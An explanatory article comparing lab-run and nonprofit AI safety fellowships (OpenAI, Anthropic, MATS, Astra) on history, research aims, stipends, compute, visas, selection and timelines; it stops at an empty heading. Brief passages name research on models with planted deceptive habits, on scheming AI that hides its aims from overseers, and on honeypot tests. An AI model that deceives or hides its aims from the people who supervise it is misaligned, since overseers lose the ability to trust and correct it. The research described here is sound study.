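# The OpenAI Safety Fellowship compared with other lab-run fellowships for outside safety researchers

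## What are these fellowships, and where did they come from?

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a programme in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pays people from outside its staff to research the safety of advanced AI systems for about five months. OpenAI announced it in April 2026 as a pilot, and the first fellows are due to finish in February 2027. Several similar programmes already existed. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run a larger one since early 2025. Independent nonprofits run two others, MATS and Astra, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, and a lab-run fellowship is one that such a company funds and mentors.

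### What the research is, and why a lab would pay outsiders to do it

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some study misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into computer networks. Others work on alignment, which concerns whether a system does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Anthropic says its alignment team aims to keep future models "helpful, honest, and harmless".

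OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the December 2023 announcement of a grant programme, explains why alignment is hard. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, and developers use those choices to train a second model that scores answers. They then train the first model to produce answers that score well. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI gave the example of a model far more capable than its supervisors that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run or give useful feedback on it as a result.

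Researchers approach this problem in several ways. In scalable oversight, they use AI systems to help people check the output of other AI systems. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model, partly in the hope of building something like a lie detector. Others train a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a machine cleverer than they are. Some build "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted flaw, such as a habit of deceiving, to study the flaw under controlled conditions. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

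In a mentored fellowship, a fellow does research of this kind for a fixed term, supervised by a mentor who gives regular advice. The fellow receives a stipend for living expenses and a compute budget, which is money for running or training models. Fellows who start together form a cohort. Fellows usually finish with something public, most often a paper. The recipient of a research grant normally arrives with a plan and carries it out without a supervisor, whereas a fellow may arrive with no plan and choose from projects that mentors propose. Fellows are not ordinary employees either. In *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, Anthropic told applicants to its first cohort that it would not officially employ them.

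Anthropic also explained there why it wanted such people when it already had its own research staff. During the previous year, its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and many of the results had appeared at leading venues. One project tested whether debates between language models lead to more truthful answers. Anthropic concluded that newcomers could speed up its safety work, whatever their previous experience, and that many capable engineers wanted to enter the field but did not know how. It also argued that safe AI needs a diversity of perspectives. OpenAI had made much the same case for newcomers a year earlier, when it called alignment a young field in which they could contribute a great deal.

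The labs also have a more self-interested reason to run fellowships. Good researchers are scarce, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes AI companies offering some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A fellowship lets a lab watch someone work for several months before deciding whether to make an offer, and it costs far less than a bad hire at those prices.

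### The announcement of April 2026

OpenAI (2026) published its call for applications on 6 April. The fellowship's stated aims were to support independent research on safety and alignment and to "develop the next generation of talent". It was open to researchers, engineers and practitioners outside the company, from backgrounds including computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction.

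OpenAI's list of priority areas is broad. It includes standard topics in technical safety research, such as safety evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour), robustness, and agentic oversight (supervising AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). It also includes ethics, privacy-preserving safety methods and the most severe kinds of misuse, and the list is not exhaustive. For all topics, OpenAI wanted empirical work that other researchers could use.

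OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research by the end of the programme, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Anthropic set a stricter goal for its first cohort, which was for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a research paper. OpenAI's looser goal suits its wider range of applicants, since a privacy specialist or a social scientist may contribute more to the field with a good dataset than with a machine-learning paper.

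In return, OpenAI offers fellows a monthly stipend, help with computing costs, a mentor from its staff, and API credits, which are prepaid use of its models through the interface for outside developers. Fellows do not get access to the company's internal systems.

In its announcement, OpenAI did not state how many fellows it would take or who would mentor them, and it left the details of pay to the application form. It also did not commit to a second cohort. One would expect this of a pilot, but it matters when comparing the fellowship with a programme that now recruits several times a year.

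### OpenAI's earlier money for outsiders

The Superalignment Fast Grants were a $10 million fund that OpenAI launched with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for the one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no previous experience of alignment, and OpenAI promised them an answer within four weeks of the closing date. *OpenAI research grants* (2023), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives that date as 18 February 2024. It also mentions a parallel OpenAI scheme for research on agentic AI systems, which pursue complex goals with little direct supervision.

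The 2023 student fellowship was closer to a scholarship than to the 2026 programme. OpenAI offered money and suggested research questions, but its announcement did not mention mentors, a cohort or a shared place to work.

The team behind the grants broke up within months. Superalignment was OpenAI's project for steering AI systems much smarter than people, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Both men, whom OpenAI credited as contributors to the grants announcement, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's public statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Four days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the 20 per cent of its computing power it had promised, and had told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group.

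A public list of the grant recipients is not easy to find, so it is difficult to trace what the $10 million paid for. The episode is still relevant to the new fellowship because it shows how much a program for outsiders can depend on a particular team inside the company. Leike moved to Anthropic, and his endorsement now appears at the top of that company's fellowship announcements.

OpenAI has also contributed to pooled funds. With Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, it supported the AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023 and holds more than $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the same four companies founded. OpenAI gave a larger sum to the Alignment Project, an alignment research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute says £5.6 million of the £27 million available came from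 OpenAI. The project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the institute announced 60 grantees. That is probably more people than in any single fellowship cohort, but the grants fund projects and do not make recipients OpenAI fellows.

### How Anthropic's programme grew

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up. It planned to take 10 to 15 people for a six-month pilot starting in March 2025, and mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals who were looking to move into AI safety. After mentor matching, which pairs each fellow with a supervisor and a project, fellows would spend 40 hours a week on research. The suggested topics included adversarial robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities and scalable oversight. Anthropic's examples of earlier work also included research on whether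 AI systems might have moral status.

Most of the first cohort produced papers, and Anthropic quickly expanded the programme. It shortened the fellowship to four months and began running several cohorts a year. By the autumn of 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, Anthropic's call for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The basic arrangement has stayed the same. The University of Chicago tells its graduate students that fellows carry out an empirical project in line with Anthropic's research priorities and aim to make the result public.

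The subject matter has widened, though. By September 2026 the programme had five workstreams, or subject tracks, which USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, listed for its students:

- AI safety
- AI security
- machine-learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- economics and policy, under the name of the Anthropic Institute

At least two of these workstreams are not strictly safety research. Work on systems and performance aims to make models train and run more efficiently. Developers use reinforcement learning, a general training method in which a model learns from rewards, to make models more capable as well as better behaved. Anthropic does not break down its total of more than 200 fellows by workstream, so that total is an upper limit on how many people the programme has brought into safety research. OpenAI's fellowship is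 best compared with Anthropic's safety and security tracks.

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic added two paid placements for people later in their careers. The first, the Anthropic Residency, is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who want to move into full-time work on safe and beneficial AI. A placement lasts between six weeks and six months, and applicants need no background in machine learning. Anthropic describes the Residency as an adaptation of the Fellows Program. It argues that, as models improve, the skill that matters most in AI research is judging which questions are worth pursuing, and that senior people from other quantitative fields often already have it.

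The second placement is the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, a four-month programme for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy scholars that begins in January 2027. According to Anthropic's job posting, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, these fellows will evaluate how well Claude reasons in their field and help improve it. A philosopher might write hard ethical cases to test the model, and an economist might set modelling problems with known answers. This is borderline safety research. Anthropic includes AI safety among the subjects where it wants better reasoning from its models, but better reasoning about law or economics also makes Claude a better product.

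### MATS, Astra and the role of Constellation

The nonprofit programmes are older than the labs' own. MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the largest and best known of the technical programmes, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory of routes into the field. Its fellows work full time with a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, or in London, and some stay on for another 6 to 12 months. Its listed mentors include people at companies that now run their own fellowships, such as Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI models, and Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that tries to detect suspicious reasoning inside AI systems. MATS has since added a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own agendas.

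Astra is a five-month programme in Berkeley for people who want to move into full-time AI safety work or start an organisation. It has two streams, one for empirical machine-learning research and one for strategy and governance. Most of the mentors listed in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* come from research groups such as Redwood Research and Truthful AI, from policy institutes and from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, rather than from the frontier labs.

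Constellation, which runs Astra, is a nonprofit with a research centre in Berkeley. It aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, including a permanent loss of human control and the entrenchment of authoritarian rule. It also does much of the practical work for the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI fellowship, and a single research programmes team supports both of them and Astra. OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation's centre, and OpenAI sent applicants with questions to a Constellation email address. Anthropic's applicants also use a Constellation form, according to *AI Safety Fellow*, a listing on effectivealtruism.org.

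This arrangement makes the two kinds of fellowship harder to tell apart. In mid-2026 Constellation's list of Astra mentors included two people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and noted that they were taking part through their own organisation's fellowship, "run in collaboration with Constellation". The labs supply the money and mentors for their programmes, while Constellation, a nonprofit with its own fellowship, handles applications and provides desks. Fellows of two competing companies may well eat lunch in the same building, where Constellation serves shared meals and receives more than 300 visitors a week. This helps newcomers make contacts beyond a single company. It also means that several programmes that look separate from outside rely on one organisation and, to some extent, on the same people.

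### Google DeepMind and the other labs

Google DeepMind supports outside researchers in other ways, including through MATS, where some of its staff mentor a stream in London. MATS's *Google DeepMind* page lists Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the company, as a mentor and gives the subject as the risk from scheming AI, meaning systems that hide their real aims from the people in charge of them. One suggested project is a honeypot evaluation, in which researchers give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. Fellows rank the projects they would like, and the mentors group the fellows into small teams. The work is much like that in a lab-run fellowship, but MATS runs the programme.

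DeepMind also pays for research directly. In June 2026 it announced a funding call of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's philanthropic arm. The call is narrower than the fellowships and funds only work on multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) observes that most safety tests examine one model at a time, although millions of AI agents from different organisations may soon negotiate and trade with one another. A group of agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone would not predict.

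The funders asked for proposals in four areas: realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces; studies of how networks of agents fail or become volatile; stress tests of the systems through which agents establish identity and reputation; and methods for monitoring large populations of deployed agents. Academic and independent researchers anywhere in the world could apply until August. The call resembles OpenAI's 2023 grants more than its 2026 fellowship, because the money goes to people who already have a proposal and the announcement includes no promise of a mentor.

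DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (the maker of Grok) do not appear to run mentored safety fellowships. The evidence for this is thin. The cleverhack directory aims to cover lab-run programmes, and none of the four companies runs the ones at the top of its list, which include MATS, Astra and several British programmes. Any of the four could still have a small or invitation-only scheme. Microsoft does fund outside work by backing the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project.

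## How long do they last, where do fellows work, and what are they paid?

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and ends on 5 February 2027. It lasts 21 working weeks, or a little under five months. Some press reports call it a six-month programme, but calculating a fellow's total pay over six months would overstate it by about $19,000.

OpenAI did not give the size of the stipend in its announcement, but Scholars World, a Nigerian website that lists scholarships, published fuller terms of $3,850 a week for 40 hours of work and up to about $15,000 a month for compute. These figures are second-hand, but there are good reasons to trust them. The website's list of visa routes matches the one Constellation published for Astra almost word for word. Constellation handled applications for both programmes, so the details probably came from the real application form. The amounts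 also match what Anthropic was offering its own fellows in March 2026.

The table below gives the terms of the main programmes, which are all full time. The Anthropic Fellows Program has two rows because Anthropic has advertised a higher stipend for January 2027.

| Programme | Length | Place | Remote option | Stipend or pay | Compute budget | Benefits | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
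| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 21 weeks | Berkeley | Yes, but Berkeley preferred | $3,850 a week | Up to about $15,000 a month | Workspace, API credits | Not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 cohorts | 4 months, extension possible | Berkeley or London | Yes, within the US, UK or Canada | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | About $15,000 a month | Workspace, other research costs, benefits that vary by country | Not regular staff |
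| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 (economics and policy) | 4 months, extension possible | San Francisco | Yes, within the US, UK or Canada | $4,615, £3,440 or C$6,470 a week | About $15,000 a month | Workspace | Not regular staff |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley, with a second site in London | Rarely | $8,400 a month | Up to about $15,000 a month (empirical stream) | Workspace, shared meals, career support | Not stated |
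| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | Berkeley or London | Case by case | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month (technical) or $8,000 (non-technical) | Housing, meals, travel, workspace | Grant recipient (earlier cohorts) |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | San Francisco | Possible, especially for short placements | $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata | Dedicated budget, size not stated | Self-study time, talks | Fixed term |
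| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | 4 months | San Francisco | Sometimes, within the US | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Not stated | "Other benefits" | Fixed term, through an employer of record |

### Length and place

Fellows may stay for more or less time than advertised. MATS has the shortest programme in the table apart from a six-week residency, but it says that more than 80 per cent of fellows who apply for an extension get one. Those who take the full 12-month extension spend about 15 months there in total, roughly three times as long as an OpenAI fellow. Astra's five months also seem to depend on an extension. In Constellation's timetable for the January 2026 cohort, the main programme ended on 31 March and an extension ran to the end of June. Anthropic allows for extensions without promising them, and OpenAI did not mention any in its announcement.

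Most of this work happens in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams are in San Francisco, according to Scholars World, but its fellows have desks at Constellation's centre in Berkeley, so even fellows who move to California do not work in OpenAI's offices. Anthropic's 2026 fellows similarly worked from shared spaces in Berkeley and London, which their mentors visited. Anthropic lists shared workspaces only in San Francisco for the economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027.

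The two senior placements bring people physically closer to Anthropic. The company prefers residents to work from its San Francisco offices. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship is also based in San Francisco by default, and Anthropic asks even remote fellows to attend a week of orientation there.

OpenAI is among the more flexible about remote work. Its announcement allowed remote work without conditions, although the fuller terms say OpenAI prefers fellows to work in Berkeley so that they can meet their mentors in person. Those terms set a single dollar rate with no adjustment for location. If OpenAI applies it everywhere, a fellow who stays in a cheaper city can save far more of the stipend than one who rents in Berkeley. The nonprofits are stricter. Astra considers remote fellows only in rare cases, and MATS makes exceptions for outstanding candidates.

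### What the stipends add up to

Multiplying each rate by the length of the programme gives these totals, before tax and without extensions:

- **OpenAI:** 21 weeks × $3,850 = $80,850
- **Anthropic, 2026 cohorts:** 17⅓ weeks × $3,850 = about $66,700
- **Anthropic, January 2027, economics and policy:** 17⅓ weeks × $4,615 = about $80,000
- **Astra:** 5 months × $8,400 = $42,000
- **MATS, winter 2027:** 12 weeks × $1,600 = $19,200, plus housing, meals and travel

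The Anthropic calculations treat four months as a third of a 52-week year. MATS now quotes its stipend by the month, and a 12-week programme is slightly shorter than three calendar months, so the weekly rate depends on whether a month means four weeks or a calendar month. MATS offered a flat $15,000 for summer 2026, which is $1,250 a week, and $5,000 a month for the autumn cohort, which the cleverhack directory still lists as $1,250 a week. These figures agree if a MATS month is four weeks long. On that basis, the new $6,400 a month is $1,600 a week, a rise of 28 per cent. If MATS means calendar months, the winter total is closer to $17,700.

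OpenAI's offer was essentially the same as Anthropic's 2026 offer, but for a longer period. Its fellows earn about $14,000 more only because they work about three and a half weeks longer. OpenAI is also more generous than it was in 2023, when it announced a student fellowship that included $75,000 for living costs over a full year. The new fellows receive more than that in five months.

Anthropic has since raised its pay above OpenAI's, at least for its economics and policy workstream. In May 2026, a posting for that workstream on the job board of Accel, a venture capital firm, listed a stipend of $15,400 a month, or $3,850 a week for four weeks. The rate for January 2027 is $4,615 a week, an increase of 20 per cent. Safety fellows will probably get the same rise, since both workstreams paid $3,850 a week in the spring. This is not certain, because Anthropic refers applicants to the individual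 job posting for the current stipend. If they do, an Anthropic safety fellow will earn about as much in four months as an OpenAI fellow earns in nearly five.

Anthropic's weekly stipend has more than doubled since the programme began. The first cohort, in March 2025, received $2,100 a week for six months, or $54,600 in total. The January 2027 programme is two months shorter and pays $4,615 a week, equivalent to about $240,000 a year. That pay makes the fellowship a realistic choice for someone with a family and an established engineering career, the kind of person Anthropic originally said it wanted.

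The nonprofits pay much less. Astra's $8,400 a month works out at about $1,940 a week, half of OpenAI's rate, and MATS pays less still in cash. There is a similar gap further up the career ladder. The Anthropic Residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a resident earns roughly:

- $40,400 to $57,700 for six weeks
- $87,500 to $125,000 for three months
- $175,000 to $250,000 for six months

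The MATS Residency, the nearest nonprofit equivalent, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to cleverhack, plus benefits and up to $25,000 for relocation. The salary is around half of Anthropic's range, but MATS residents can stay much longer.

Philosophers, lawyers and economists who join the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship are also paid more than the safety fellows, although their programme has a weaker link to safety research. They earn at least $100,000 between 12 January and 8 May 2027. Even at the new rate, an Anthropic safety fellow would earn at least $20,000 less for a placement of about the same length. Anthropic wants people with a doctorate or equivalent research experience for the Conceptual Reasoning posts, which explains some of the difference.

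### Housing, tax and exchange rates

Of the two nonprofits, MATS pays for housing, meals and travel, while Astra fellows find and pay for their own homes. Constellation does provide Astra fellows with shared meals. The MATS stipend works out to about $6,900 per calendar month, $1,500 less than Astra's. A room in Berkeley could easily cost $1,500 a month, so a MATS fellow may have as much left over as an Astra fellow, or more. The lab-run fellowships still leave fellows with much more. OpenAI's pays about $16,700 per calendar month, $9,800 more than MATS, and few fellows would spend that difference on rent and food.

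MATS may not provide free housing for the whole of a long placement. During an extension, it raises the stipend to $7,680 a month and continues to support compute costs, but it mentions housing only for the first 12 weeks. The extension stipend adds between $46,080 and $92,160 to the total, depending on how long the extension lasts.

Tax is harder to compare because it depends on where fellows live and on their legal status. The position is clearest for Conceptual Reasoning fellows. Anthropic directs their work, but their legal employer is an employer of record, a company that normally runs payroll and deducts tax. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS by contrast told earlier participants to regard their stipends as a private grant from a nonprofit and warned that they might owe tax on the money in their country of residence.

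In the United States, a fellow whose stipend counts as a grant normally owes income tax on it. If it counts as self-employment income, the fellow generally also owes a 15.3 per cent tax on most of it towards Social Security and Medicare, which would be about $11,400 on OpenAI's $80,850. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which treatment applies, so applicants would be wise to ask before comparing its offer with a salary.

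Benefits can also be worth thousands of dollars, particularly to Americans who would otherwise buy their own health insurance. In its March 2026 posting, Anthropic offered fellows "access to benefits" that varied by country. The terms on Scholars World include a workspace and help with visas, but no insurance or paid leave. OpenAI's 21 weeks also include Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year.

Anthropic used to pay fellows outside the United States less than those in it. The January 2027 rates of $4,615 and £3,440 imply an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. Anthropic seems to use a similar rate for its Residency, for which the British posting copied in Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) gives a range of £265,000 to £375,000. At $1.34 to the pound, the £2,310 a week that Anthropic paid in Britain in 2026 was worth about $3,100, a fifth less than its American fellows received.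 The Canadian figures show the same gap.

Anthropic appears to have closed the gap between its American stipend and its British and Canadian ones. Between the two postings, the weekly stipend rose by 20 per cent in US dollars, but by 49 per cent in pounds and 50 per cent in Canadian dollars. Fellows in Britain now receive about £59,600 for four months, up from £40,000. Anthropic also quotes a euro rate of €4,110 a week, although fellows must still be in the US, the UK or Canada. Even Anthropic's old British rate was high by local standards. LASR Labs, a London programme in which small teams spend 13 weeks on a technical safety project, pays £15,000, according to cleverhack. That is about £1,150 a week, half of what Anthropic paid in London in 2026.

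### What the compute budget buys

The labs pay their fellows at least twice as much as the nonprofits do, but offer similar compute budgets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Astra's empirical stream all provide about $15,000 a month for compute, and MATS provides technical fellows with up to $16,000.

The nonprofits have had to spend heavily to keep up. MATS gave each fellow in its summer 2026 programme $12,000 for compute over 12 weeks. A technical fellow in the winter 2027 cohort can spend up to $48,000 over the same length of time, counting every four weeks as a month. The compute budgets elsewhere are about $72,000 for 21 weeks at OpenAI, $60,000 for four months at Anthropic and $75,000 for five months at Astra. Most of these figures are upper limits. OpenAI, for instance, provides the money "as needed", and a fellow studying survey data or privacy law may need very little.

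Fellows can spend compute money on renting GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Prices vary by chip and supplier. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for a high-end GPU, $15,000 buys 5,000 hours, enough to run about seven GPUs nonstop for a month. At $2 an hour, it would be enough for about ten. With that much computing power, a fellow can retrain small and medium-sized open models many times and compare the results. It is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, which takes many thousands of chips.

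The other main use is paying for access to a company's models through its API. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers outside researchers up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for a year. A fellow spending the full $15,000 a month would use that up in two days. Anthropic (2026) offered scientists working on rare genetic diseases up to $50,000 in Claude credits over six months, which is about $8,300 a month, or a little over half of a fellow's budget.

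It is unclear whether OpenAI's API credits are part of the $15,000 or added to it. A fellow who wants to rent GPUs or run the same test on other companies' models, such as Claude, needs part of the budget in cash, because the credits only cover OpenAI's models.

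## Who can apply, and how are fellows chosen?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires fellows to have a doctorate, published papers or previous work in machine learning. OpenAI ranks research ability, technical judgement and execution above "specific credentials", and Anthropic's policy is much the same. But the applicants are strong, and for many people outside North America and Britain, lacking a work permit is a bigger obstacle than lacking a degree.

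### Skills, references and time

The main technical requirement is Python, the programming language that most machine-learning researchers use. Anthropic requires fluency. The OpenAI terms that Scholars World published describe a good candidate as someone who can "code well in Python", which could exclude some of the social scientists and privacy specialists OpenAI invites to apply. An economist who analyses data for a living would probably meet that standard, but a privacy lawyer who has never programmed would not, even though privacy is one of OpenAI's priority areas. The terms present Python as a sign of a good fit rather than a strict minimum, so OpenAI may have made exceptions.

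OpenAI also looks for prior research experience, but this can be in a field other than machine learning, such as physics or psychology. Anthropic's stated requirements were lower. In its March 2026 posting, it offered places to promising technical people regardless of experience, though it preferred those interested in a full-time job at the company afterwards. USC Viterbi recommended the January 2027 cohort to students graduating in December.

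Astra asks for slightly more subject knowledge. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists Python and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and says that some mentors prefer fellows with advanced knowledge.

Anthropic's two senior placements have different entry requirements. Anthropic wants Conceptual Reasoning fellows to have a PhD, finished or in progress, or equivalent experience. Applicants must also use Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in their daily work, which could rule out more philosophers than the PhD requirement does. For the Residency, Anthropic looks for a record of leading ambitious technical work.

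All of the fellowships ask for references. OpenAI asked for referees' contact details. Scholars World lists reference letters among the required documents, but OpenAI's own wording is the better guide. Providing contact details is also easier for applicants, who do not have to request a letter for a place they will probably not get. Astra requires at least two references and encourages applicants to include someone from Constellation's network. This helps people who already know the field, and newcomers have no obvious way to make up for it. Neither lab states a similar preference.

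The full-time commitment is hardest on students. OpenAI's programme runs through the autumn term and into the spring, so a student would have to take leave or persuade the university to count the fellowship towards a degree. Anthropic's January start is easier for December graduates, and its July start works for summer graduates.

### Work permits

OpenAI was much more open to foreign applicants than Anthropic. According to Scholars World, it could support fellows on a J-1 visa, which the United States gives to exchange visitors, and foreign students who already held an F-1 student visa. Students could use one of two schemes:

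- **Curricular practical training (CPT)** covers work that forms part of a degree. OpenAI accepted only the full-time version.
- **Optional practical training (OPT)** allows up to a year of work in the student's field, usually after graduation.

Both schemes require approval from a designated school official, the person at a university who handles student visas. OpenAI also invited applicants with other visa situations to explain them on the form.

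Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. They must already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, or obtain it themselves, and they must stay in that country during the programme. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship accepts only people with permission to work in the United States.

Suppose a software engineer in Bangalore wants to apply. Scholars World lists OpenAI's fellowship as open to all countries, so OpenAI could take her on a J-1 visa or let her work from home. Working from home would avoid the visa, but Bangalore is at least 12 hours ahead of San Francisco, so she or her mentor would have to meet early in the morning or late at night. Anthropic would not accept her unless she got her own work permit, and she could not do its fellowship from India. She might get a permit through Britain's Young Professionals Scheme, which lets Indian graduates aged 18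 to 30 work there for up to two years, but she would first have to win a place in a ballot, so she could not rely on it.

An Indian student at an American university is in a much better position, because an OPT permit would let them work in the United States for a limited time. With one, they could probably apply to both companies. The work has to relate to the student's degree, which is easy to show for a computer scientist and harder for a historian.

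A German applicant living in Berlin has nearly the same problem as the engineer in Bangalore, because EU citizens lost the automatic right to work in Britain after Brexit. Canada's working-holiday scheme may be the easiest way into Anthropic's programme for Germans aged 18 to 35. It gives them an open work permit for up to a year, long enough for a four-month fellowship. But Anthropic's shared workspaces for its 2026 fellows were in Berkeley and London, so these fellows would move to Canada and still work remotely.

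Anthropic's rule is unusual among the main programmes. Astra offers the same J-1 and student routes as OpenAI, and MATS sponsors J-1 visas for fellows who need them, according to cleverhack. A lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason, because Anthropic sponsors visas for its permanent staff and Constellation, which runs Astra, manages applications for Anthropic. Anthropic may not want to sponsor people who are not its employees and may leave after four months. The rule closes the lab programme with the most places to many capable people who live in India or the European Union.

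### From application to offer

OpenAI selected fellows in three stages. Reviewers first looked at the application and references. Applicants who passed then completed technical assessments and interviews. The last stage was a live interview with one or more potential mentors.

Anthropic's process begins the same way. According to Rumage, applicants send a résumé, work samples, professional references and an explanation of why a particular area of research interests them. Anthropic conducts a first review and a reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. It runs its safety and security tracks together and asks people to apply only to the one that suits them better.

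The two processes differ most at the last stage. An OpenAI applicant has to convince a possible supervisor, so a good candidate could be rejected because no mentor works on the right subject or has time for another fellow. Anthropic describes its last stage more generally as a discussion of research, and it pairs fellows with mentors and projects separately. That should make it easier for a strong generalist to get in without an obvious mentor or project. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Anthropic's interviewers could also be potential mentors.

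Neither company has published its technical assessments, but they may resemble Astra's, because Constellation handles all three programmes. Astra applicants take a coding test while Constellation checks their references, then complete work tests (short samples of the job) and an interview. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd* mentions a round on CodeSignal, a commercial service for online programming tests. Speed and accuracy in Python therefore matter early, before anyone has examined a candidate's research ideas in depth.

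The senior placements use similar steps in a different order. According to Jobmeerkat, Residency applicants have a call with a recruiter, then a technical assessment, a research discussion and finally a reference check. Checking references last helps senior applicants who may not want their current employer or university to know they are applying. Conceptual Reasoning applicants typically do a take-home exercise, then discuss possible projects with researchers and potential mentors. They must also answer a question about Anthropic's policy on using AI in applications. Such policies matter more now that models can complete many coding tests and write plausible research proposals.

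### How long applicants wait

OpenAI accepted applications from 6 April to 3 May 2026. It promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July, almost 12 weeks after the deadline, and the fellowship began on 14 September. In 2023, OpenAI had promised applicants for its safety grants an answer within four weeks.

Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis, with a cut-off for each cohort. Opportunities for Youth's *Launch Your AI Career with the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives 26 April as the cut-off for a 20 July start. The cut-off for the January 2027 cohort was 18 October. Anthropic does not give a date by which applicants will hear back.

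The table compares these dates with those of other recent rounds.

| Programme and cohort | Applications closed | Decisions due | Start | Days from closing to decision | Days from closing to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | 3 May | 25 July | 14 September | 83 | 134 |
| Anthropic Fellows, July 2026 | 26 April | Not stated | 20 July | Unknown | 85 |
| Conceptual Reasoning, 2027 | 28 October | 20 November | 12 January | 23 | 76 |
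| Astra, January 2026 | 26 September | 6 November | 5 January | 41 | 101 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 7 June | Not stated | 28 September | Unknown | 113 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 6 September | Not stated | 19 January | Unknown | 135 |

OpenAI's total of 134 days was one day shorter than MATS's for its winter cohort. But OpenAI's applicants could wait twice as long for a decision as Astra's did, and more than three times as long as Conceptual Reasoning applicants. Plausible reasons are that OpenAI was running the programme for the first time, and that it had to check references and arrange interviews with mentors who have their own research to do. It may also have told some people well before 25 July.

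The wait was hardest for applicants with another offer. Someone who applied to both labs in April could have won a place in Anthropic's July cohort, which started five days before OpenAI's deadline for decisions. That person might have had to turn down Anthropic without knowing whether OpenAI would accept them, or start at Anthropic and then consider leaving within a week. A job offer creates the same problem, because few employers will hold a position open for almost three months. A candidate can ask the employer for more time or the fellowship for an early answer, but either may refuse.

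Applicants who wanted only a place starting in the autumn had an easier time. Astra had the same application deadline as OpenAI, for a programme in the same season. *MATS Autumn 2026 fellowship apply by June 7th* advertised a ten-week programme with a deadline five weeks after OpenAI's, so people could use it as a backup while they waited. They still risked having to accept MATS or Astra before hearing from OpenAI, which pays far more. OpenAI probably lost some good candidates this way, and those with the most offers were the most likely to go elsewhere.

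The 51 days between the decision on 25 July and the start on 14 September could also be too short to leave a job or get a visa. Many Indian technology companies require 60 or 90 days' notice, and three months is common in German professional contracts. A J-1 applicant needs paperwork from an approved sponsor before an interview at a US consulate, and the American immigration service can take months to issue an OPT permit. CPT would have been quicker for students who qualified, because the university authorises it.

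Missing a deadline matters less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic may consider late applications for a later cohort, and in 2026 it recruited for starts in May, July and the autumn. OpenAI has not announced a second round, so anyone who missed the 3 May deadline may not get another chance. Astra keeps an expression-of-interest form open between rounds, as do most of the programmes in cleverhack's directory.

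### How hard it is to get in

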